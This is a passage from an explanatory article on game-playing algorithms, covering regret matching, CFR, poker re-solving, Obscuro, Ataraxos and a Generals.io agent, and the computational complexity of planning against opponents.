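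When Shafiei and colleagues gave the two simulated players different exploration constants, the first ended up throwing scissors 81% of the time. An opponent who always threw rock would earn 87.5 points per round against that strategy.

Here the players need the right probabilities, whereas UCT looks for the single best move. A rule called *regret matching* finds these probabilities. The player keeps a total regret for each throw, and after each round adds how much more that throw would have earned than the one it made. It then chooses each throw with a probability proportional to that throw's total regret, counting negative totals as zero.

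In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, suppose the player throws rock and loses to paper, scoring −1. Paper would have scored 0 and scissors 1, so the regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. Next time, the player throws paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. If it throws scissors and loses to rock, the total regrets become 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors, and the probabilities become 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

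The probabilities keep changing, but if both players follow the rule, the average probabilities over all rounds approach an equilibrium. Lisý, Kovařík and colleagues (2013), in *Convergence of Monte Carlo Tree Search in Simultaneous Move Games*, proved a similar result for whole game trees. The search approaches an approximate equilibrium if the selection rule keeps average regret low and never stops trying any move. Their proof covers a variant that passes a position's average result up the tree instead of its latest one.

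In theory, the choice of search variant matters. *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2015) constructs a move-selection rule that keeps regret low but still leads the standard search far from equilibrium. In experiments, regret matching and another common rule avoided this failure.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

*Counterfactual regret minimisation*, or CFR, applies regret matching to every information set in a game. Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced it in 2007, and it became the basis of the strongest poker programs. It works by repeating five steps:

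1. Give each player a strategy, at first choosing all actions with equal probability.
2. Go through the whole game tree and calculate what each action would earn if both players followed their current strategies afterwards.
3. At each information set, calculate the regret for each action, which is what it would earn minus what the current strategy earns. Weight this by the probability that chance and the opponent would lead the game there.
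4. Add the regrets to running totals, and use regret matching to set the next strategy.
5. After many rounds, return the average strategy.

Step 3 leaves out the player's own probability of getting there, as if the player had tried to reach that point. This is why the regret is "counterfactual". It lets the player learn about situations that its current strategy avoids. In symbols, the total regret for action *a* at information set *I* is

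$$R_T(I,a)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{h\in I}\pi^t_{-i}(h)\,\bigl[u^t(h,a)-u^t(h)\bigr].$$

Here *h* runs over the positions in the information set, and π<sub>−*i*</sub>(*h*) is the probability that chance and the opponent lead the game to *h*. The first of the other two terms is the player's expected payoff in round *t* if it takes action *a* at *h*, and the second is its expected payoff if it follows its current strategy.

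In the poker example, each player starts by choosing both options half the time. The first round gives these numbers, with payoffs for the player who is choosing:

| Situation | Option | Payoff | Weighted regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner has the high card | Bet | 1.5 | 0.125 |
| | Check | 1 | −0.125 |
| Planner has the low card | Bet | −0.5 | 0.125 |
| | Check | −1 | −0.125 |
| Opponent faces a bet | Call | 0 | 0.25 |
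| | Fold | −1 | −0.25 |

Only betting and calling have positive regret, so in the second round the planner always bets and the opponent always calls. A bet with the low card now loses two chips, which raises the regret for checking with that card to 0.375, against 0.125 for betting. In the third round the planner therefore bluffs only a quarter of the time. The frequencies keep swinging, but their averages approach the equilibrium, in which the planner bluffs with a third of its low cards and the opponent calls two thirds of bets.

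CFR needs memory in proportion to the number of information sets. Long and colleagues report that the largest poker games researchers could solve grew from about 10<sup>7</sup> states in 2003 to 10<sup>12</sup> in 2010, and credit the latest gains to CFR. Even skat, with at least 1.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> information sets, is too large for CFR.

A version that samples parts of the tree can run during play. The 2018 version of *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search* describes it as the sampling method that converges fastest in small games. In larger games, it often plays worse than simultaneous-move tree search because its estimates vary so much from sample to sample.

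### Solving part of the game during play

A poker program can compute a rough strategy for the whole game in advance and then work out the current hand more precisely. The second step is difficult because the rest of a hand, unlike the rest of a chess game, isn't a separate game.

When players can't see everything, solving one part of a game on its own can produce a strategy that an opponent can exploit. Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors throws first, out of sight, and the planner solves only its own reply. If the planner assumes that the opponent threw each option with equal probability, every reply earns 0 on average, so "always rock" is a correct solution to this smaller problem. But an opponent who expected that reply would have thrown paper.

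In 2014 Neil Burch and colleagues published a remedy. At the start of the smaller game, for each hidden state it might be in, the opponent chooses whether to play on or accept what that state was worth under the strategy computed earlier. In rock-paper-scissors, that value is 0 for every throw. If the planner always answered with rock, an opponent holding paper would play on and win, while one holding rock or scissors would accept 0. The planner can hold the opponent to 0 only by choosing each throw with equal probability. Adding this choice ensures that the new strategy is no easier to exploit than the old one, provided the solver computes it exactly.

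DeepStack and Libratus used *re-solving* of this kind to beat professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players can bet any amount. DeepStack re-solved the game at each decision and used neural networks to estimate values where its search stopped. Libratus computed a strategy for a simplified game in advance and refined it during each hand. In January 2017, Libratus beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands.

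These methods need a list of every position that matters to either player's reasoning. The list must include positions the planner knows are impossible but the opponent might consider possible, positions the opponent might think the planner considers possible, and so on. In two-player hold'em, the list contains about 1.6 million pairs of hands. In games with more hidden information, it can become far too long to use.

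### Obscuro in Fog of War chess

In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. From one player's point of view, there are often a million possible positions and can be a billion. Poker methods would need a list that can contain 10<sup>18</sup> positions, according to Zhang and Sandholm (2026) in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*. They give an example of two positions that look unrelated but are connected by nine levels of "I think that you think".

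Their program, *Obscuro*, cuts this chain short. It ignores a position if the planner knows that the opponent knows that the planner knows it isn't the real one. It also keeps a list of every position that fits what it has seen, and takes a random sample of up to a few hundred at each turn. It then chooses a move in five steps:

1. Build a small game from the sampled positions and the search tree saved from the previous turn.
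2. Compute an approximate equilibrium of this game with a fast version of CFR.
3. Add positions to the tree. One player follows the equilibrium strategy while the other also explores, using a rule based on PUCT. Stockfish evaluates the new positions as if all the pieces were visible.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until time runs out.
5. Choose at random among at most three of the most probable moves. If the strategy does not look safe, play the most probable one.

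Obscuro, which runs on an ordinary computer, scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the previous best program. It won 97 of 100 games against people of varying strength, then beat the top-ranked human player 16–4. That match took two days, so the player had a night to study the first ten games.

Zhang and Sandholm also had Obscuro play versions of itself with one feature missing or replaced, at five seconds per move:

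| Change to the opponent | Obscuro's score |
|---|---|
| No limit on random choices in step 5 | 70.2% |
| Strategies kept fixed from the last turn at information sets the planner has ruled out | 58.0% |
| Both players explore in step 3 | 53.3% |
| Equal weights for all starting positions in the small game | 53.3% |
| A simple count of pieces and visible squares instead of Stockfish's evaluation | 81.9% |

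Of the search features, the limit on randomness mattered most. An equilibrium player needs to be unpredictable, but the computed strategy is only approximate, so some of its unlikely moves are probably mistakes. Stockfish's evaluation mattered even more, but the version without it still scored 55% against the previous best program.

Doubling the thinking time helped less as the time per move grew. Up to half a second per move, a version with twice as much time as its opponent scored 56 to 57%, a lead of about 45 Elo points. From two seconds to sixteen, it scored only about 52%, a lead of about 16 points.

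Zhang and Sandholm point out that ignoring positions in this way isn't always sound, because an ignored position can still affect the best decision. Using Stockfish to evaluate positions adds another error. Stockfish assumes that both players can see everything, so strategy fusion returns where the search stops, as it does when other programs delay the guess. Obscuro beat the best human over 20 games, which shows that these errors are rare or hard to find in normal play, but doesn't establish an upper limit on how much a program trained to exploit Obscuro could win.

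### Ataraxos in Stratego

Obscuro can still list every position that fits what it has seen. That is impractical in Stratego, a war game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, because there are more than 10<sup>33</sup> possible arrangements. A piece's identity stays hidden until it fights, and a player wins by capturing the enemy flag. An earlier research project used millions of dollars' worth of computation on the game without reaching the level of the best humans.

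Sokota and colleagues built *Ataraxos*, a program that learns to guess the hidden pieces. One neural network learned to arrange the pieces and another to move them, both by self-play. A third, the *belief network*, then learned from the resulting games how likely each arrangement of hidden pieces is, given what a player has seen.

Plain self-play can cycle through the same strategies when information is hidden. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that learns to beat its current self switches from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Ataraxos avoided this with a penalty that kept its play close to random early in training. The penalty and the size of the training steps shrank together as training went on.

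During a game, Ataraxos searches before each move:

1. The belief network generates many possible arrangements of the opponent's pieces.
2. For each candidate move, the program plays on from these arrangements for 40 plies, with the move network choosing for both sides, and averages the network's estimates of the final positions.
3. It adjusts the probabilities of its moves with one more step of the kind it used in training, and picks a move at random from the result.

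The simulated play avoids strategy fusion because the move network's input is limited to what the player to move would see. The program stays unpredictable because it adjusts its move probabilities by one limited step instead of switching to the move with the highest average result. A search took about 1.3 seconds.

Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and more titles than any other Stratego player. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. The games were spread over three weeks, and Niemeijer earned extra money for each win or draw. He knew the program would not change its strategy, so he could look for weaknesses between games. This makes the result more convincing than that of an ordinary match, but the attackers trained against KataGo had far more than 20 games to find weaknesses. At the 2025 world championship, visitors won 2 of 40 games against Ataraxos.

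The search assumes that the opponent plays like Ataraxos itself. The belief network learned from self-play, so it may guess badly when a person arranges the pieces unusually. To reduce this risk, Sokota and colleagues randomly switched off parts of the network during training, which helps it deal with unfamiliar positions.

Training cost a few thousand dollars and used about a five-hundredth of the earlier project's computation. Programs using the same methods beat three two-time world champions at a shorter form of Stratego and the best existing programs at *dou dizhu*.

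### A Generals.io player without search

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that needs no search during play. In Generals.io, two players expand their armies across a grid and try to capture each other's base. Each player sees only the area around their own territory, and both move every half second. A scoreboard shows each side's total army and land, so a player can partly infer what the opponent is doing out of sight.

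The program learned entirely from self-play, using only wins and losses, in seven days on four graphics chips. During a game, its network picks each move directly. Over two months on the public ranking, it finished first in all ten weekly standings and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It also beat the two highest-rated human players 189–67 and 32–18. The first of them played the unchanging program far more often than Niemeijer played Ataraxos, but won only about a quarter of the games.

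The program appears to keep track of where the enemy base might be, although it has no separate belief network. Straka and colleagues found a part of the network that concentrates on one region of the map. After the armies had met but before the base was visible, that region contained the base 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a random guess among the 64 regions. They could not show that the program uses this information to choose its moves.

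## How hard is it to compute a best plan against an opponent?

Most of the planners described so far stop early, sample or simplify because an exact calculation would take too long. Computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, can show whether a faster exact method might exist. The theory is about how the work grows as a problem gets larger, so researchers apply it to generalised games, such as chess on an *n* by *n* board.

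### Four classes of problems

A problem belongs to the class *P* if a program can solve it in polynomial time, which means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as *n*<sup>3</sup>. Three larger classes matter for games:

- *NP* contains the problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Finding 300 people on a social network who are all friends with each other seems very hard, but checking a given list of 300 is easy.
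- *PSPACE* contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- *EXPTIME* contains the problems that a program can solve in exponential time, such as 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps.

Each class contains the ones before it. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. A polynomial-time method for one complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in the class.

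Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that more time lets programs solve more problems, which implies that EXPTIME is larger than P. An EXPTIME-complete problem therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm. By contrast, nobody has proved that P differs from NP or PSPACE.

Deciding whether a player can force a win is usually in PSPACE if the game ends after a polynomial number of moves. Minimax may take exponential time on such a game, but it needs to store only the line of play it is currently examining. If pieces can move back and forth, a forced win may take exponentially many moves, and deciding whether one exists can be EXPTIME-complete.

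### Chess, checkers and Go on large boards

| Game on an *n* by *n* board | Difficulty | Is a polynomial-time method impossible? |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (Fraenkel and Lichtenstein, 1981) | EXPTIME-complete | Yes |
| Checkers (Robson, 1984) | EXPTIME-complete | Yes |
| Go with the basic ko rule (Robson, 1983) | EXPTIME-complete | Yes |
| Go with a ban on repeating any earlier position | At least as hard as all of PSPACE | Only if P ≠ PSPACE |
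| Othello (Iwata and Kasai, 1994) | PSPACE-complete | Only if P ≠ PSPACE |
| Hex (Reisch, 1981) | PSPACE-complete | Only if P ≠ PSPACE |

Small differences in the rules can affect a game's complexity class. Go's basic ko rule only stops a player from immediately recapturing a stone to restore the previous position. Under the stricter ban on repeating any earlier position, a program has to consider the whole history of the game, and nobody knows the exact class. The chess result leaves out the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. With a similar limit that grows polynomially with the board, games are short enough to analyze in polynomial space, and James Storer showed in 1983 that chess is then PSPACE-complete.

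### Is P different from PSPACE?

Quanta Magazine (2025) describes the relationship between P and PSPACE as one of the central questions of complexity theory. A proof that P ≠ NP would also show that P ≠ PSPACE, because PSPACE contains NP. Whether P equals NP was still an open problem on 3 December 2026. That day, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that he did not expect a proof that P ≠ NP in his lifetime "by man or machine". A week earlier, Scott Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he now felt a proof was "not far".

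Aaronson was reacting to a series of AI-generated proofs. One of them settled an algebraic version of the problem, which asks how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) called this proof the most important complexity result of the year so far. The proof doesn't settle the original question, which covers every kind of program.

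Another 2026 proof, by OpenAI in October, refuted the *exponential time hypothesis*, on which some hardness results depended. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of three-part conditions, takes time 2<sup>*cn*</sup> for some constant *c* above 0, where *n* is the number of variables. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the results that researchers had derived from it may still be true, but they now need other proofs. For example, in 2015 Mark Braverman, Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein used the hypothesis to argue that, in games with separate payoffs, even approximating the Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff takes more than polynomial time. The board-game results above did not rely on the hypothesis.

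Some games have become easier to solve. In a mean-payoff game, two players move a token along the links of a network forever. Each step gives one of them the amount written on the link, and the outcome is the long-run average. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for these games, but *OpenAI Math* (2026) lists a *quasipolynomial* one, whose running time grows roughly like *n* raised to a power of log *n*, far more slowly than exponential.

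### Growth says little about one board

Ordinary chess has one board size and a finite number of positions, so in principle a program could look up the best move for each position in a table of fixed size. The EXPTIME result therefore doesn't prove that 8 by 8 chess is hard to solve. It is hard because there are so many positions, roughly 10<sup>44</sup> by common estimates.

A method whose running time grows more slowly can also be useless at any realistic size. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated when OpenAI's 3-SAT method starts to beat trying every combination. The version with the best growth rate tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, while the observable universe contains only about 2<sup>266</sup> atoms.

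### Solved games

*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) describes several senses in which a game can be "solved". An *ultra-weak* solution gives only the result of perfect play from the starting position. A *weak* solution also gives a strategy that guarantees this result against any replies. A *strong* solution covers every position that can arise.

| Game | Possible positions | Positions searched | Result | Kind of solution |
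|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four (2025) | 4.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> | All | First player wins | Strong |
| Checkers (2007) | 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> | About 10<sup>14</sup> | Draw | Weak |
| Othello (2023) | About 10<sup>28</sup> | Around 10<sup>18</sup> | Draw | Weak |

Between 1989 and 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues computed the result of every checkers position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion of them, and then searched forward from the start of the game until the lines of play reached those positions. The result of Connect Four has been known since 1988, but Markus Böck's 2025 solution covers every position.

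Takizawa used estimated scores only to choose which Othello positions to search. He estimated the scores of positions with 50 empty squares and selected a set that would prove a draw if the estimates were right. He did the same for positions with 36 empty squares, then solved the selected ones exactly with a modified Othello program. Whenever an exact result differed from its estimate, he selected more positions to solve, until the whole proof relied on exact results.

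A weak solution doesn't have to take advantage of mistakes. The second player in the five-counter game loses with perfect play, so any strategy secures that result, even one that takes a single counter when the first player mistakenly leaves three. *Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2024) proposes a solution that fixes this by giving the exact value of every position that can arise when one player always plays a chosen best move and the other plays anything. With it, the second player in the example would know to take all three counters.

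Under ideal conditions, finding a weak solution requires examining about *b*<sup>*d*/2</sup> positions, the best case for alpha-beta, while finding a strong one requires examining about *b*<sup>*d*</sup>. Takizawa's method needs at most about *d* times as many positions as a weak solution. With 10 moves per position and 20 plies, that is 10<sup>10</sup> positions for a weak solution, 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> for Takizawa's method and 10<sup>20</sup> for a strong solution. He used the method to solve Othello on a 6 by 6 board, where an attempt to list every position ran out of storage. In Connect Four, his kind of solution covered 9,074 times fewer positions than a strong one. That experiment used the existing strong solution to put the best moves first, so it shows how large the new solution is but not how much work it takes to find.

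In one game on an endless grid, two players take turns claiming squares, and one of them, Maker, tries to complete a given shape. Mathematicians had settled the game for every shape except Snaky, which has six squares. *OpenAI Math* also includes the result that Maker can complete Snaky in 21 moves.

Chess and Go remain unsolved. Go has about 2 × 10<sup>170</sup> positions. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025), which solves a small version of a single-player puzzle, notes that for some games even counting the positions is hard.

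### Is a weak opponent easier to plan against?

A weak opponent is easier to plan against if the planner can predict its moves. In the earlier chess example, with 35 moves per position and 8 plies, only the planner's own moves would then branch, so the search would need 35<sup>4</sup> leaves, about half of alpha-beta's minimum. In a short game against a known, fast program that doesn't randomise, a winning plan is a list of moves that a program can check by playing it out. Deciding whether a winning plan exists is therefore in NP instead of PSPACE-complete.

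An opponent who moves at random is weaker still, but the planner has to average over all of its replies. Without shortcuts, the planner must examine every leaf in the tree, as plain minimax does. In 1985 Christos Papadimitriou showed that planning against a random opponent in short games is PSPACE-complete, as it is against a perfect opponent.

### Hidden information

How much harder hidden information makes planning depends on whether researchers measure the difficulty against the size of the game tree or the size of the rules. In 1992 Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed that a program can solve a two-player zero-sum game in time polynomial in the size of its tree if both players have *perfect recall*, meaning that they never forget what they saw or did.

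They overcame the problem that the number of strategies grows much faster than the tree. A player who receives one of 13 cards and then bets or checks has 2<sup>13</sup>, or 8,192, strategies. But a mixed strategy needs only 13 numbers, one betting probability for each card. Koller, Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel later used such probabilities to write the whole game as a compact linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

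Without perfect recall, the problem is NP-hard, or at least as hard as every problem in NP. Koller and Megiddo's argument turns a 3-SAT problem, which asks whether variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is satisfied, into a game. Chance picks a condition, and the player picks a variable from it. The player then forgets the condition, says whether the variable is true or false, and wins if the answer satisfies the condition. The player is certain to win only if their answers satisfy all the conditions at once, so finding a perfect strategy means solving the 3-SAT problem. A bridge partnership resembles a forgetful player, because the partner who plays next doesn't know the cards the last partner acted on.

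Hidden information can make the problem much harder when researchers measure the computation required against the size of the rules. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether one side can force a win. "Short" means that the number of moves is polynomial.

| Who plays | Short games | Games of any length |
|---|---|---|
| Two players who see everything | PSPACE | EXPTIME |
| Two players with hidden information | PSPACE | Doubly exponential time |
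| Two partners who cannot share information, against an opponent | Exponential time even if a program can check a proposed plan | No method always works |

The doubly exponential result is from John Reif (1984). A player who cannot see everything has to plan for each set of positions the game might be in, and *N* positions form 2<sup>*N*</sup> sets. The number of positions is exponential in the size of the board, so the number of sets is doubly exponential.

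Short games with hidden information are harder to solve when the goal is the best average payoff instead of a certain win. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian showed in 1997 that computing the best average payoff takes exponential time in general, because the players may have to bluff.

Gary Peterson and Reif proved in 1979 that no method can always decide whether partners with different information can force a win. Suppose an opponent asks two partners separately to recite, symbol by symbol, the steps a computer program goes through until it stops. The opponent secretly asks one partner to be a step ahead of the other at times and checks that the two recitations fit together. Neither partner knows which comparison is under way, so their only sure way to win is to recite the program's true steps, which works only if the program stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can always decide whether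 a program stops, so no method can always decide whether the partners have a sure win. The game has finitely many positions, but the recitation can be arbitrarily long. The result doesn't apply to bridge, because a deal ends after 52 cards.

Listing the positions that fit a player's observations can be hard on its own. Christopher Solinas and colleagues (2023) proved that finding even one is intractable in the worst case. For example, a player might know only that the opponent's secret moves solved a difficult puzzle, so finding those moves requires solving the puzzle. Poker avoids this because the possible hands are easy to list. Zhang and Sandholm suspect that in Fog of War chess, a program cannot efficiently decide whether two positions are linked by a chain of "I think that you think" reasoning, which is one reason Obscuro doesn't follow these chains to the end.

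Some positions in Fog of War chess are still simple enough to solve by hand. Stannat (2026) proves that a king and queen can always beat a lone king if White knows where the black king starts, even though White may not see it again until the end. White moves its king into a corner with the queen beside it. Black can't safely capture a queen next to the white king, because White would then capture the black king and win. The white king and queen then sweep the board line by line, shrinking the area where the black king could be.

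A king and one rook, which always win in ordinary chess, cannot guarantee a win from some starting positions in Fog of War chess, but a king and two rooks can. These results are only about guaranteed wins, so a player with one rook might still win most of the time by moving unpredictably.

### Several types of opponent

Uncertainty about what the opponent wants also makes the problem harder. In a Stackelberg game, where the planner commits to a strategy that the opponent sees, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm (2006) showed that the planner can compute the best commitment in polynomial time if there is only one type of opponent. For each possible reply, the planner solves a linear program to find its best mixture of actions that makes the opponent choose that reply, then picks the mixture with the best result.

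With several types, the program has to consider combinations of replies. The earlier example has two types and two targets, a ferry terminal and a fuel depot, so there are four combinations. Let *p* be the probability that the patrol guards the terminal.

| First type attacks | Second type attacks | When this happens | Lowest average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | Depot | *p* from 0.2 to 0.8 | 2 |
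| Terminal | Terminal | *p* up to 0.2 | 2 |
| Depot | Depot | *p* from 0.8 | 2 |
| Depot | Terminal | Never | – |

With ten targets and five types, there are 100,000 combinations. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it unless P = NP. Programs can often discard many combinations early, and security agencies have used such programs on games with a few types.

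Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that planning for a limited number of steps under uncertainty about the state of the world is PSPACE-complete, even without an opponent. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed that no algorithm solves every case when the number of steps is unlimited. Nested beliefs multiply the work in an interactive POMDP, because the planner also has to solve a planning problem for each model of the opponent, each model of the planner inside those models, and so on. With ten models at each level, a planner at level 3 may have to solve 10 + 100 + 1,000 such problems before its own.

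### Opponents with limited memory

Game theorists often represent an opponent of limited ability as a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state determines a move, and the other player's move determines the next state. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, a machine with three states can always copy the planner's previous move.

Itzhak Gilboa (1988) studied how hard it is to compute a best response to such machines. A planner that knows the machine can treat its states as places on a map and find the most profitable route in polynomial time. With several opponents, the map needs a place for each combination of their states, so ten opponents with ten states each require 10 billion places. Gilboa showed that the problem is NP-hard when the number of opponents is unlimited.

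Elchanan Ben-Porath (1990) found a similar obstacle when the planner faces one machine from a known list and knows only the probability of each. Finding the best response is NP-hard if the list can be long. To see why, suppose each machine represents one condition of a 3-SAT problem. All the machines behave identically while the planner plays a sequence of moves that stand for true or false. Afterwards, a machine cooperates forever if the sequence satisfied its condition and punishes forever if it didn't. A sequence that earns cooperation from every machine therefore solves the 3-SAT problem.

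If the opponent is a computer program, there may be no program that plays a best response to it. John Nachbar and William Zame proved this in 1996 for a large class of repeated games in which later rounds count for less.

### Learning how an unknown machine plays

A planner that doesn't know the machine has to learn about it during play. In rock-paper-scissors, there are about 6 × 10<sup>34</sup> possible machines with ten states and no randomness. Before each round, the planner could work out what every machine consistent with the game so far would throw next, and predict the most common answer. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least a third of the remaining machines, so the planner makes fewer than 200 mistakes and wins all the other rounds. But no computer can store a list of 10<sup>34</sup> machines, so the obstacle is computation.

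Against other opponents, the planner also lacks information. Suppose a machine plays all three throws with equal probability until the planner makes one particular sequence of 20 throws, after which it throws rock forever. This machine needs only 21 states, but there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences, and the planner can't tell from the machine's play which one is right.

Yoav Freund, Michael Kearns and colleagues (1995) therefore looked for kinds of opponents that a planner can efficiently learn to beat. One of their methods works for any game against a machine, even one that randomises, provided that random play by the planner soon takes the machine through all its states. The machine with the secret sequence does not meet this condition. They also gave methods for two particular games against opponents that follow a simple rule based on recent moves or on statistics of the whole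 match.

Some opponents punish an early mistake forever, so a planner that experiments may lose the chance of a good result. Lance Fortnow and Duke Whang (1994) called these opponents' strategies *vengeful*. No single plan can be best against all of them, because one may punish a move that another requires. Fortnow and Whang introduced a "grace period" to allow for early mistakes when comparing strategies.

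### Predicting an opponent who is also learning

These learning methods assume that the opponent follows a fixed rule. If the opponent is also trying to predict the planner, the two predictions can conflict. Suppose each player in rock-paper-scissors predicts the other's next throw with certainty and chooses the throw that beats it. If both predictions were right, each player would beat the other, which is impossible.

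In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave conditions under which two such players do learn to predict each other. Each starts with beliefs about the other's strategy in the whole repeated game, updates them by Bayes' rule, and plays a best response. If each player's initial beliefs give some probability to what the other will actually do, their predictions become accurate and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

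Nachbar (1997) showed how demanding this condition is. Suppose each player can learn to predict any opponent strategy in some set, and the set includes simple modifications of each of its strategies. In many repeated games, a player's best response to their beliefs then lies outside the set, so the opponent isn't prepared to learn it. Making the set larger doesn't necessarily help, because the best response can lie outside the larger set too.

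In rock-paper-scissors, both players can still predict each other correctly if both randomise equally. Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) removed this possibility in matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. They changed each payoff by a small random amount known only to the player who receives it. A rational player is then willing to randomise only if they predict that the opponent will play heads with one exact probability, which depends on the player's own private payoffs. Otherwise, the player chooses one side for certain, and an opponent who predicted this would exploit it. Foster and Young proved that, whatever learning rules the players use, their predictions are substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time.

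This result assumes that both players are perfectly rational, learn only from each other's moves and don't know each other's payoffs. Relaxing an assumption can change the conclusion. In 2003 Foster and Young showed that nearly rational players who occasionally test and replace their model of the opponent can stay close to equilibrium most of the time. A planner can also predict an opponent that doesn't learn during the match, such as the frozen copy of KataGo that the ring attacker exploited.

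A planner also doesn't need accurate predictions to protect itself. Low-regret methods, such as the one Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997, give more weight to moves that would have done well so far. Over 10,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, their method guarantees an expected average of at least about −0.015 points per round against any opponent, including one that knows the method and tries to predict the planner's moves.
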